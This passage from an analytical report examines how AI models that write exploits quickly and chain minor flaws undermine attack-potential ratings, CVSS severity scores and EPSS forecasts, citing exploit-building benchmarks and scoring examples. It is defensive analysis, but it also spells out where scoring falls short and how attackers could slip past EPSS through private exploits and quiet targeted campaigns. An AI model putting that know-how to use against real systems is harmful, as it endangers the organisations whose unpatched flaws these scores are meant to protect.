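| Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |

The combined total must reach 16 for a Basic rating and 31 for High. The same amount of time earns more points in the exploitation half, presumably because an attack that is slow to carry out on every card threatens fewer people than one that is slow to discover but quick to repeat.

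The smart-card scheme treats building the first exploit as part of identification, although security writing usually places it under "exploitation". Most official statements about AI concern identification. ENISA (2026) says that vulnerability discovery is becoming industrialised, which lowers the marginal cost of finding flaws. It also quotes a warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, that the latest models can produce attack paths "that previously required deep specialist knowledge". CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, the source of that warning, also describes the best systems as matching and sometimes exceeding human researchers. Euronews (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told the European Parliament in July that models could build exploits in minutes or hours at a fraction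 of the cost of trained humans. These are general judgments, and none includes a figure that an evaluator could convert into points.

AI can save less effort in the exploitation half of a software attack, where a good script already removes most of the need for skill. It could still help attackers who don't have the script and reduce the labour of repeating an attack against many targets. ENISA says frontier models can run whole campaigns. The smart-card rules are written on the assumption that the first attacker shares everything, although, according to a footnote, rival criminal groups may not. If a second group can use a model to rediscover the attack with little effort, the first group's refusal to share will protect fewer cards.

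### Which points AI can remove

AI affects the scores for software attacks most. Suppose an expert needs three months to break a product over a network, using public information and ordinary equipment. Under the Common Criteria, the attack scores 10 points for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 16 is rated Moderate. A product certified against Enhanced-Basic attackers could keep its certificate despite the flaw. If an AI model reduced the work to less than a day, the total would be 6 if an expert directed the attack and 0 if a layman did. Both totals are rated Basic, so the product would fail at every level. The Windows exploits that Mythos Preview wrote within hours would score 0 for time.

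A physical attack can keep a high rating even if AI does all the intellectual work. An attack that needs a difficult window of opportunity, sensitive inside information and bespoke equipment scores 24, which is still High, before the evaluator counts any time or expertise. Under the smart-card rules, bespoke equipment, such as a machine costing over €200,000, should lead to at least a Moderate rating. AI also can't supply the hundred sample cards or the unobserved hour with someone else's car that an attack might need.

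Knowledge lies somewhere in between. AI can't read a document that a manufacturer keeps in a secure room, but ENISA says that AI-assisted reverse engineering can help people understand code faster. If an attacker can recover a design from the product, the document's secrecy is worth fewer points. Equipment can also become cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI. Breier and Hou report that tools for some hardware attacks now cost tens or hundreds of dollars, and under the smart-card rules, the equipment tables will need periodic revision as computing power grows and tools become cheaper.

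The car standard is more sensitive to small time savings because its time scale jumps from 4 points at one month to 17 for anything longer, up to six months. If an AI shortened an expert's software attack from six weeks to four, the car total would fall from 23 to 10 and feasibility would rise from low to high. On the Common Criteria scale, the total would fall from 13 to 10 and the attack would stay in the same band. Both scales give zero time points to an attack that takes 20 hours and to one that takes 20 minutes, although an attacker who needs only minutes can try many more targets in a day.

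It is also unclear where an evaluator should record the AI. It could reduce the expertise score, the time score or both. It could also count as equipment, since the smart-card definition covers software and online services. The Common Criteria manual says that strong equipment no longer implies a strong attacker when the tools are freely distributed and need little skill, which fits a public chatbot well. But under the manual, equipment also counts as bespoke if it is so specialised that its distribution is controlled. Read literally, this would give a model available only to approved organisations 7 points, one more than the human expert it replaces. That might be reasonable while access stays restricted, but the rating would be outdated once a similar model became public.

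### Inconsistency before AI

Raters disagreed about these scores before AI attackers were a concern. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its worked example, about guessing a short numeric code, totals 1 point and rates this below Basic, although the manual's table starts Basic at 0.

Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found the car ratings inconsistent and often unrealistic, partly because analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. They also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that this factor fails to separate remote attacks from physical ones. In their own analysis, Breier and Hou scored four hardware attack steps under different assumptions about the attacker. One step could receive any of the four feasibility ratings for the same device, depending on whether someone had already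 published the method and whether the attacker owned the car.

Much of that spread comes from combining the effort to find an attack and the effort to repeat it in one score. The first attacker may need months and a later one only days, but ISO/SAE 21434 has no rule for separating the two. AI would make them harder to separate, because a first attacker with a capable model may need no more time than a later attacker used to.

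The smart-card method has a different weakness. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, complains that evaluators use it for products it was never designed for. O'Donoghue chairs the group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and their software. Connected devices face mainly remote attacks, but the smart-card tables give points for the number of physical samples. The method also deals poorly with attacks that combine several flaws. In O'Donoghue's example, a real attack on the protected part of a phone's processor used four vulnerabilities, each worth only six to eight identification points on its own.

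A product can also be weaker than the separate ratings of its flaws suggest, because one flaw may make another easier to exploit, according to the Common Criteria manual. Official concern about AI centres on AI's ability to link flaws in this way. ENISA writes that low-risk vulnerabilities "can no longer be deemed harmless", since attackers can chain them into working exploits. Residual vulnerabilities in certified products are worth reassessing for the same reason, even if each was scored correctly.

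### Certifiers' response so far

Certification specialists have started to discuss AI attackers but have not published new point values for them. O'Donoghue's slides from May 2026 list "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the factors that affect the time needed to build an exploit, but give no number for it. At the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome that autumn, the agenda for the panel *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* included the calculation of attack potential. A talk there, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), favoured adapting the existing process over replacing it. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) presents a new ISO project, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", as a way to evaluate AI products, which is a different problem from rating attacks by AI.

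The smart-card rules already contain one way to lower a score over time. When someone invents a new type of attack, the time and expertise needed to develop it count toward the score only until a date the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as available and give no points for inventing it. Certifiers could handle AI-built attack techniques the same way, but only after a technique had appeared, and a smart card typically stays in use for three to five years.

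Better point values also wouldn't help with flaws the laboratory never finds. ENISA's smart-card document estimates that testing a new chip takes about three person-months, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. An attacker running many copies of a model could search more thoroughly. Another conference talk, ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, warns that products built with AI are becoming too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the usual resources. Laboratories can use the same models, which may help them find more flaws before certification.

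Neither scale appears to have been publicly tested against an AI attacker. Such a test could give a model attacks that laboratories have already scored, then compare the time and human help it needs with the points they assigned. Outsiders would struggle to run it because the smart-card document only outlines attacks and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed examples and reference ratings. For now, the argument that these scales overrate the difficulty of software attacks rests on the scales' definitions and on results from other tests, such as Anthropic's work on Windows.

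## CVSS severity scores and the meaning of attack complexity

Unlike the certification scales, CVSS has no factor for expertise, although critics often treat its Attack Complexity metric as a measure of the skill an attacker needs. Easier access to skill therefore affects CVSS scores less directly than certification ratings. The meaning of Attack Complexity matters because the metric can move a flaw from one severity band to another, and many organisations set patching deadlines by band.

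### How the base score works

FIRST released version 3.1 of CVSS in 2019 and version 4.0 in 2023. Hellsten and colleagues describe 3.1 as the most widely accepted version. Its formula is simple enough to calculate by hand. An analyst, often at the company that makes the software, chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Seven of these values become numbers in the formula, and the eighth, Scope, changes the formula.

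| Metric | What the analyst decides | Numbers in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
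| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much the attack exposes data, alters it or stops the system working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each) |

Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw over a network, needs no account and no help from a user, and can do serious damage on all three counts. If the damage stays within one security boundary, the calculation is:

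- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8

If attack complexity is high, the metric's weight drops from 0.77 to 0.44, which lowers the exploitability score to 2.221 and the base score to 8.1. Critical severity starts at 9.0 and High severity at 7.0, so this one metric moves the flaw from Critical to High.

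The effect is usually smaller. A typical flaw of the kind in Anthropic's Windows test scores 7.8 with low attack complexity and 7.0 with high attack complexity, and both scores are in the High band.

### What counts as complex

In CVSS version 3.1, FIRST defines attack complexity as high if a successful attack depends on "conditions beyond the attacker's control", so the attacker must put in some measurable effort before expecting success. A footnote explains that the definition requires some effort but doesn't specify how much. The rating would therefore stay high even if an AI model cut the extra work from a month to an hour.

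FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and has advanced knowledge of the target, including its default defences. If an exploit succeeds every time, attack complexity is low, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". In version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability".

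The Windows kernel flaw from June 2026 shows how much attack complexity can differ from the difficulty of writing an exploit. The flaw scored 9.8, which the CVSS formula allows only when attack complexity is low, yet Microsoft rated exploitation "less likely". Both ratings can be right, because an exploit can be hard to write but work every time once written.

Analysts apply the metric this way in at least some cases. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) reviews the scores that software companies give to flaws in their own products. In one case in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026), the company had chosen high complexity and the NVD analyst changed it to low. The analyst's explanation, which doesn't mention skill, was that they had found no race condition (a dependence on precise timing), no secret specific to the installation and no need for the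 attacker to sit between two communicating parties.

Version 4.0 splits these conditions between two metrics. Attack Complexity now covers only defences the attacker must get around, and a new metric, Attack Requirements, covers circumstances that happen to make an attack harder.

| Condition for success | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a built-in defence, such as randomised memory addresses | High complexity | High complexity |
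| Obtaining a secret specific to the target | High complexity | High complexity |
| Winning a race condition | High complexity | Attack Requirements present |
| Sitting on the network path between the target and another system | High complexity | Attack Requirements present |

FIRST made the split because getting past a defence takes much more exploit engineering than repeating an attack until the timing works, yet both lowered the CVSS 3.1 score by the same amount. The new definition of complexity explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes. The older definitions that CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* compares also omit skill. In the first version of CVSS, for example, high complexity meant conditions such as unusual settings or a victim having to open an email.

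The wording gives the critics some support. Version 3.1 counts effort "in preparation or execution", and an analyst could reasonably treat weeks of exploit writing as preparation. Version 4.0 describes complexity in terms of exploit engineering and mentions "non-trivial customization", without specifying for whom. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 CVSS users in which Wunder and colleagues found that ratings differed between people, and even for the same person over time, largely because some metrics, such as Scope, were ambiguous. Some analysts may well be rating complexity "high" because an attack looks difficult to them.

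The criticism better fits methods that rate the attacker's skill, such as the risk-rating method of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. CVSS does not rate it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, compares the two methods and mentions the argument that AI has made attacker knowledge too easy to obtain for it to count as an obstacle. Accepting that argument would mean changing OWASP ratings, but not correctly assigned CVSS base scores.

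### Whether complexity still matters to an AI attacker

A definition that ignores skill could still become useless if AI models easily overcame every condition it lists. They can overcome some of these conditions. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for Linux and other operating systems that dealt with both race conditions and randomised memory addresses, either of which would justify a high complexity rating in CVSS version 3.1.

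Standard defences still hinder AI attackers. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. With these defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, though not to zero. A metric that records whether an attacker must get past such defences therefore still helps separate harder targets from easier ones when the attacker is an AI.

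Other ways of grading complexity have done worse. *CyberBinGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can build exploits from software patches, graded tasks by properties of the program, the trigger and the fix. Kimi averaged 6.2 hours and $42 on medium-complexity tasks but only 5.5 hours and $34 on high-complexity ones. Claude spent longer on low-complexity tasks than on high-complexity ones. These grades are not CVSS ratings, and an agent may spend less time on a hard task because it gives up sooner, but the results suggest that features that look difficult to people are a poor guide to an AI model's workload. The full CVSS score may also be a poor predictor of an AI's success, since *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) found success rates near 68% in every severity band, though on simplified test applications.

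### The weights and Exploit Maturity

The amount by which high attack complexity lowers a CVSS score may assume a human attacker, even if the definition of complexity does not. To build the 3.1 formula, FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands and then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula's numbers to fit those bands. For version 4.0, FIRST reduced about 15 million possible combinations of metric values to 270 groups and asked experts to compare the severity of pairs of groups. It turned their answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players. Five members of the working group then marked the boundaries between severity bands, and FIRST averaged their choices.

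The scores therefore reflect what human experts considered severe at the time, and those experts may have had human attackers in mind. FIRST says that network flaws score higher under Attack Vector because more people could potentially exploit them. The published method doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons why the experts scored complex attacks lower. If, similarly, they did so because few people could carry out such attacks, AI has weakened the case for the lower score. If they did so because complex attacks fail more often even for capable attackers, the *ExploitGym* results support keeping it.

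The assumption of a human attacker is clearer in Exploit Code Maturity, an optional adjustment in version 3.1. It multiplies the base score by a factor that ranges from 0.91 if no exploit code is available to 1 if reliable code is widespread. FIRST explains that easy-to-use public code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers. It also says some proof-of-concept code needs substantial changes "by a skilled attacker". In the worked example, a lack of exploit code reduces the score from 9.8 to 9.0. If the attack is also complex, the score is 7.4, although the damage would be the same.

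In version 4.0 the adjustment is called Exploit Maturity and has three values, apart from a default for missing information:

- "Attacked" applies if someone has reported an attack or if tools exist that simplify one.
- "Proof-of-Concept" applies if exploit code is public but there are no known attacks or such tools.
- "Unreported" applies if none of these is known.

The default value for Exploit Maturity has the same effect as "Attacked", so a published base score already assumes the worst about attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the criticism that CVSS relies on their lack of skill. The score falls only when an organisation checks its threat intelligence and finds no sign of an attack. FIRST increased the effect of this adjustment in version 4.0, partly because of complaints that many base scores were too high.

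Lowering the score makes sense if exploits take so long to write that defenders usually hear about them before attacks become common. Mythos Preview wrote its eight Windows exploits within hours, and a criminal with a similar model would have no reason to publish the results. A flaw could then remain "Unreported" until someone detected the first attack. The absence of public exploit code is weaker evidence of safety when an attacker can produce the code privately on the day of the patch.

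It is also unclear whether an AI model counts as a tool that simplifies an attack. FIRST gives an exploit toolkit as an example and says the tool may be "publicly or privately available". If general-purpose models count, every flaw that a capable model can exploit would be rated "Attacked", and the adjustment would lower few scores. If the tool must target the particular flaw, a general-purpose model would not affect the rating.

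FIRST's working group could settle how to score attack complexity for AI attackers by publishing a worked example, without changing any formula. As of September 2025, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG* page described the group's current work as improving the documentation and examples for version 4.0. That version also has an optional metric called Automatable, which doesn't affect the score.

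### Minor flaws in combination

CVSS rates flaws one at a time, but an attacker can use several in sequence. In its guidance for both versions, FIRST suggests scoring such a chain by combining the least restrictive conditions for attack with the most serious impact, though it notes that this is "not a formal metric".

FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives an example of chaining two flaws. One lets an outsider run code with limited effects if a user cooperates, and it scores 6.3 under the 3.1 formula. The other gives full control to someone who has an ordinary account on the machine, and it scores 7.8. Together they let an outsider take full control if a user cooperates, and the chain scores 8.8. If the first flaw didn't need the user's cooperation, it would score 7.3 and the chain would score 9.8, so two flaws rated High would combine into one rated Critical.

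An analyst can score a chain only after someone has noticed that its flaws can be combined, which is harder when they are in different companies' products. Finding such combinations takes expert attention, and AI could greatly reduce how much is needed. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model combined low-severity bugs, which would normally have sat in a backlog, into a more severe exploit. Other leading models found many of the same bugs but did not combine them. Anthropic also reports a web browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities.

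Cloudflare doesn't give the number of chains or the CVSS scores of their parts, so its account shows that such chains exist but not how common they are. The model also worked on the company's own code in a controlled environment. In *Are CVSS Scores Becoming an Obsolete Metric?* (Roche, 2026), Shimon Tolts, head of the security company Copperhelm, goes further and argues that Mythos "proves the model is broken" by showing how attackers chain flaws that defenders ignore. But Cloudflare and Anthropic were testing Mythos, not observing attackers.

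Attackers have many minor flaws to combine. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The other 73%, almost 17,000, fell in the lower bands. These are the model's own estimates, and some of the flaws may not be real. The share in the lower bands could also be larger, because AI-assisted reports can overstate severity. A speaker from NVIDIA gave this warning at a forum on AI-enabled discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue of CVEs.

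Chains threaten severity-based patching less than one might infer from these numbers, because fixing any necessary link breaks the chain. In FIRST's example, an organisation that patches every High flaw would fix the one that scores 7.8, and the outsider could no longer take full control by that route. The dangerous chains are made entirely of flaws below the organisation's cutoff. Nobody appears to have published how often an AI model can build such a chain. At the CVE Program's forum, a speaker from the security company Qualys called for CVE information to record better how flaws relate to one another, which would at least help defenders find known chains.

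### Deadlines based on severity bands

A base score contains no estimate of how soon an attack will come, but organisations add one when they set a patching deadline for each severity band. Roche reports that such deadlines date from a period when people found and exploited flaws more slowly, and Tolts mentions windows of 24 hours and 30 days. If a company allowed one day for Critical flaws and 30 for High ones, rating the attack in the worked example as complex would give attackers 29 more days. That delay might be reasonable if a human specialist needed weeks to meet the extra conditions, but it is much harder to justify if an AI model can meet them in an afternoon.

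The Black Duck director's criticism in TechRadar is strongest here, but redefining Attack Complexity wouldn't stop a team from reading "complex" as "not urgent".

Fixed cutoffs have a similar effect. Under the payment card industry's security standard, as FIRST described it in 2019, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. A network flaw that exposes a little data after a user's click scores 4.3 if the attack is simple and 3.1 if it is complex. The merchant would have to fix the first but could leave the second in place indefinitely, and an attacker could still combine it with other flaws.

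Shorter deadlines would help, but only up to a point. Cloudflare says it has spoken with more than one security team that now aims to have a patch running within two hours of a CVE's release. The company notes that a team that needs a day to check that a patch breaks nothing else can meet that target only by skipping the check, and that the resulting faults tend to be worse than the original flaw.

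## EPSS and the prediction of attacks from past attacks

A team that can't patch everything within hours has to decide what can wait. EPSS helps by comparing each flaw with those attacked in the past. It doesn't rate the attacker's skill, so none of its inputs become wrong when that skill becomes easier to get. But its forecasts depend on attackers choosing targets over the next month much as they did in the past, and AI could change those choices.

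### From attack records to a daily probability

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes five steps. The EPSS team collects information about every published CVE, and it collects records of attacks. It trains a model to find which kinds of information are associated with attacks, then tests and adjusts the model. Every day, it updates the information and reruns the model to give each CVE a new score.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports that EPSS also uses the flaw's CVSS metrics and keywords from its description, besides the vendor, age, exploit code and online mentions. The EPSS team records when each item appeared. If someone adds an exploit to Metasploit, a widely used testing toolkit, the model can relate that date to the attacks before and after it.

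The attack records come from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers), network intrusion sensors and detection software on individual computers. They include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Attacks on a flaw often come in bursts, so a report that someone has exploited it is little use for training without a date. A listing in the KEV catalog shows only that an attack happened at some point in the past. The team wants to predict what attackers do afterwards, so it uses the catalog as one of the model's inputs and not as part of the outcome.

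The model trains on 12 months of data. To test a design, the team goes back 14 months, trains the model on the first 12 and checks its predictions against the last two. FIRST says it has also tested how performance declines as a model ages.

The resulting score is the probability that sensors will record exploitation activity on at least one of the next 30 days. The daily calculation ignores recent attacks on the flaw, for two reasons given in FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. First, commercial partners supply the attack records, and a score that jumped whenever their sensors detected something would reveal data they sell. Second, when no attack is recorded, the records don't show whether nobody attacked the flaw or nobody noticed, so a model that relied on recent sightings would rate every flaw without one as safe. FIRST therefore describes EPSS as "pre-threat intel" and tells users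 that evidence of exploitation should override the score.

Most EPSS scores are close to zero. 蔡小靚 (2026), in *Day 9｜EPSS*, looked up seven flaws and found that one with a score of 9.5% ranked above 95% of all CVEs. If attacks on different flaws are independent, 100 flaws with a 1% score each still have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere within 30 days. If the true probability for each flaw were 2%, the chance would be 87%. Independence would be less realistic if one AI system attacked many flaws at once.

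### What a threshold buys

Security teams usually pick a cutoff and patch everything above it. FIRST doesn't recommend one, because organisations differ in staff and risk tolerance, but it illustrates the trade-off with data from October 2023. At the start of that month, 139,473 CVEs had a version 3 CVSS score, and sensors recorded exploitation activity against 3,852 of them in the next 30 days.

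| Strategy | Flaws to patch | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 10% or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The severity rule catches more of the exploited flaws, but only by marking 57% of all the CVEs for patching. Research that FIRST cites found that most organisations can fix 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. The EPSS rule marks 2.7% and still catches almost two thirds of the exploited flaws, though it misses 1,417 of them.

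Both rows include flaws that attackers had been exploiting for years and flaws they had only just begun to exploit. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study from the period of EPSS version 3, found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted vulnerabilities published more than ten years earlier. A long-running attack is easier to forecast than the first attack on a new flaw, so overall performance figures are weak evidence of how well EPSS handles the flaws that AI attackers are likely to reach first.

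### Five versions

EPSS began as a simple formula and has become much more complex.

| Version | First scores | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2021 | 16 inputs, and a formula that fits in a spreadsheet |
| 2 | February 2022 | Hundreds of inputs, daily scores and a 30-day forecast |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs and attack data from more partners |
| 4 | March 2025 | New model |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better ranking, calibration and recognition of exploit code |

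Version 1 estimated whether attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its publication. Jacobs and colleagues explain that users found this impractical because they decide what to patch in the next cycle, not the next year. From version 2 on, the team used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. These trees let the effect of one input depend on the others, so public exploit code might matter more for one vendor's products than for another's. *SecScore* (2024) reports that F1, a measure that combines efficiency and coverage, rose from 0.299 in version 1 to 0.451 in version 2 and 0.728 in version 3.

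Version 5 of EPSS went live on 15 June 2026 and assigns scores to more than 318,000 CVEs. In a comparison on data from 4 May 2026, it scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. On this scale, a random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.0, according to Empirical Security, the company that trains and runs the model. In a press release, Empirical Security (2026) said it had partly trained the model "with the Mythos crisis in mind". The changes listed in its announcement are general improvements to the modelling, calibration, data feeds and software that recognises exploit code, and none of them represents an attacker's use of AI.

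A new version of EPSS can change a flaw's score even if the flaw itself hasn't changed. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day version 5 went live. A team that keeps the same cutoff across versions may therefore select a different number of flaws.

### Last year's attackers as a guide

AI could change the inputs to EPSS without making its forecasts wrong. Suppose AI models lead researchers to publish exploit code for twice as many flaws, and attackers continue to use such code as often as before. The scores of the affected flaws would correctly rise at the next daily update. The model fails when the relationship between inputs and attacks changes, for example because attackers start exploiting flaws for which nobody has published code. Daily updates don't correct that error, so the team has to retrain the model on records of the new attacks.

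EPSS has been retrained infrequently. In an FAQ written when version 3 was current, FIRST promised to update the model at least twice a year. But *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) used daily EPSS files for decisions between March 2025 and the end of April 2026, and all of those files have the same model identifier, dated 14 March 2025. If the identifier is accurate, the scores available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 came from a model trained on attacks more than a year old.

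The age of version 4 also complicates the comparison with version 5, because a model trained on more recent attacks should do better on data from May 2026 even if its design is no better. Empirical Security doesn't say how much of the 23% improvement came from newer data and how much from better methods. If most of it came from newer data, version 5 could lose much of its advantage within a year or so, and sooner if attackers change their habits faster than before.

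### How AI attackers could defeat the forecast

AI attackers' speed is the most obvious threat to EPSS. Of the flaws in Cyentia's data that attackers eventually exploited, half were first attacked within 139 days of publication. Many flaws therefore had months to attract discussion, exploit code and a higher score before the first attack. On the day of a patch, EPSS has little information beyond the vendor, the description and the type of flaw. Mythos Preview wrote its Windows exploits in hours, so an attacker with a similar model could strike before more informative inputs exist.

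Some flaws have no score by then, because EPSS covers only CVEs with a published record. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE identifiers that were already public elsewhere but had no such record. An attacker can read the advisory for one of these flaws while a defender who relies on EPSS has no score for it.

AI attackers could also keep their exploit code private, which would weaken the exploit-code input just as it weakens the Exploit Maturity adjustment in CVSS. Version 5's improved software for recognising exploit code can't detect unpublished code. Retraining would reduce the weight the model gives to public code, but it wouldn't add another warning sign to replace it.

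EPSS could also overestimate risk if AI makes exploit code easy to write and websites such as GitHub fill up with code that doesn't work. Shaikh points out that EPSS counts exploit code without checking that it works. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) adds that EPSS doesn't consider the code's popularity, which might help separate useful exploits from junk. Better classification in version 5 could reduce these false alarms, though Empirical Security gives no separate figure for its effect.

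Sensors miss some attacks, especially targeted ones. In an example from 蔡小靚, EPSS gave a 1.7% chance of exploitation to a Juniper flaw that CISA had listed as exploited. The flaw requires local access, and attackers had used it only against a few chosen targets. Honeypots are much better at detecting indiscriminate attacks than targeted ones. Narrow campaigns are common even without AI. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reached more than 10% of organisations.

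If no sensor records an attack, the training data counts it as no attack. If AI attackers favour quiet, targeted operations, a retrained model would learn to treat the flaws they use as safe. Retraining can at least partly account for fast attacks and private exploits, so targeted attacks are harder to deal with. It isn't clear that AI will lead attackers to favour targeted operations. An AI agent that tries thousands of targets would create many sensor records, which would eventually improve EPSS.

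### Scores when flaws entered the KEV catalog

One way to test EPSS is to look up the scores that flaws had before CISA confirmed attacks on them. Shaikh cites two such studies. In 2024, Parla found that scores were often low or missing when high-severity flaws entered the KEV catalog, and Gordeychik found the same pattern among additions in 2025. Parla's study and the additions Gordeychik examined both predate models like Mythos Preview, so low scores at the time of listing are an older weakness of EPSS and aren't by themselves evidence of AI attackers.

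In a vendor study, *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, Netzer (2026) examined 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before it. All 22 scores jumped on the second day after listing, which accounted for 54% of all the movement. Netzer concludes that EPSS mostly confirms a risk defenders already know about.

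But the KEV catalog is one of the inputs to EPSS, so the score should jump shortly after a listing. The jump doesn't show how much warning the score gave beforehand. A flaw whose score stayed at 40% for two months before its listing would count as having no early movement, although 40% is a very strong warning. Netzer also doesn't explain how the 22 flaws were chosen, and works in marketing at Nucleus Security, which sells a competing threat rating. Only one flaw in the sample, in HPE OneView, showed a strong rise before its listing, and it had public exploit code and heavy media coverage.

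Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a better-controlled test at the University of Milan. They took all CVEs published in two periods, reconstructed each one's scores from 30 days after publication, and removed those already in the KEV catalog. They then selected the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by CVSS, and counted how many of the CVEs that CISA added to the catalog over the next 180 days were in each group.

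| CVEs published | In KEV within 7 days | Added on days 8–30 | Added on days 31–210 | Of these last, caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 70 | 22 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 27 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

For the 2025 flaws, EPSS was clearly better than CVSS and about eight times better than chance, since a random 5% would have caught two of the 40. CVSS would have caught at most nine, no matter how the researchers broke ties between flaws with the same score. For early 2026, which score did better depends on how ties are broken. EPSS's success rate fell from 40% to 27%, but the 11 cases from early 2026 are far too few to tell whether attackers were changing.

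One vulnerability in the study is a counterexample to Netzer's account. It was published on 19 December 2025, and a week later EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation. By day 30 the score had risen to 63.8%. CISA didn't list the vulnerability until 11 March 2026, so a team that followed the score would have had more than seven weeks' notice.

The flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo removed are more worrying than the ones EPSS missed. Of the 132 flaws from 2025 that entered the catalog within 210 days of publication, 70 did so within a week and 92 within 30 days. EPSS could have given little or no useful warning about most of these, because CISA confirmed attacks before there was much information to base a forecast on. Attackers had probably been exploiting some of them before publication, so a forecast that starts when a CVE record appears would be too late for those, whether the attacker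 was a person or an AI.

The outcome measure also puts EPSS at some disadvantage, because CISA can list a flaw after an attack on one organisation, while EPSS forecasts activity that a network of sensors will detect. Martinuz and Ceravolo note that their 180-day window differs from the 30-day one EPSS uses, and that their results don't measure EPSS's calibration. Their study and Netzer's both used EPSS scores from before version 5, and neither identifies which attackers used AI.

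### Testing low-scored flaws with an AI system

FORGE, which Shaikh built at the software company Dynatrace, used AI agents to attempt attacks on flaws across the whole range of EPSS scores and recorded how far the agents got. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model than those in Anthropic's Windows test. A different company's model judged the results.

For each of 603 CVEs, the system built a small web application around the real vulnerable software package and then attacked it. The judge assigned one of three levels of success: "triggered" if the attack activated the flaw, "exploited" if it had a significant effect such as exposing data, and "compromised" if it gave the attacker full control.

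| Result | CVEs |
|---|---|
| No working test application | 179 |
| No evidence of success | 15 |
| Triggered | 81 |
| Exploited | 295 |
| Compromised | 33 |

The system reached at least "triggered" for 409 CVEs (67.8%), at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. The success rate was almost the same for flaws with low EPSS scores as for those with high scores.

| EPSS score | Triggered or better |
|---|---|
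| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or higher | 62.5% |

The level of success had no significant correlation with EPSS (a rank correlation of 0.062, where 1 would be a perfect match) or with CVSS (0.016). About 95% of the CVEs in the test had an EPSS score below 10%, and about the same share of the successful attacks were on those CVEs. Only 32 CVEs were in the highest band, so that band's true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 77%.

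EPSS estimates whether someone will attack a flaw, not whether an attack would work, so these results don't refute it. Shaikh accepts this distinction and concludes that the scores and test results measure unrelated properties.

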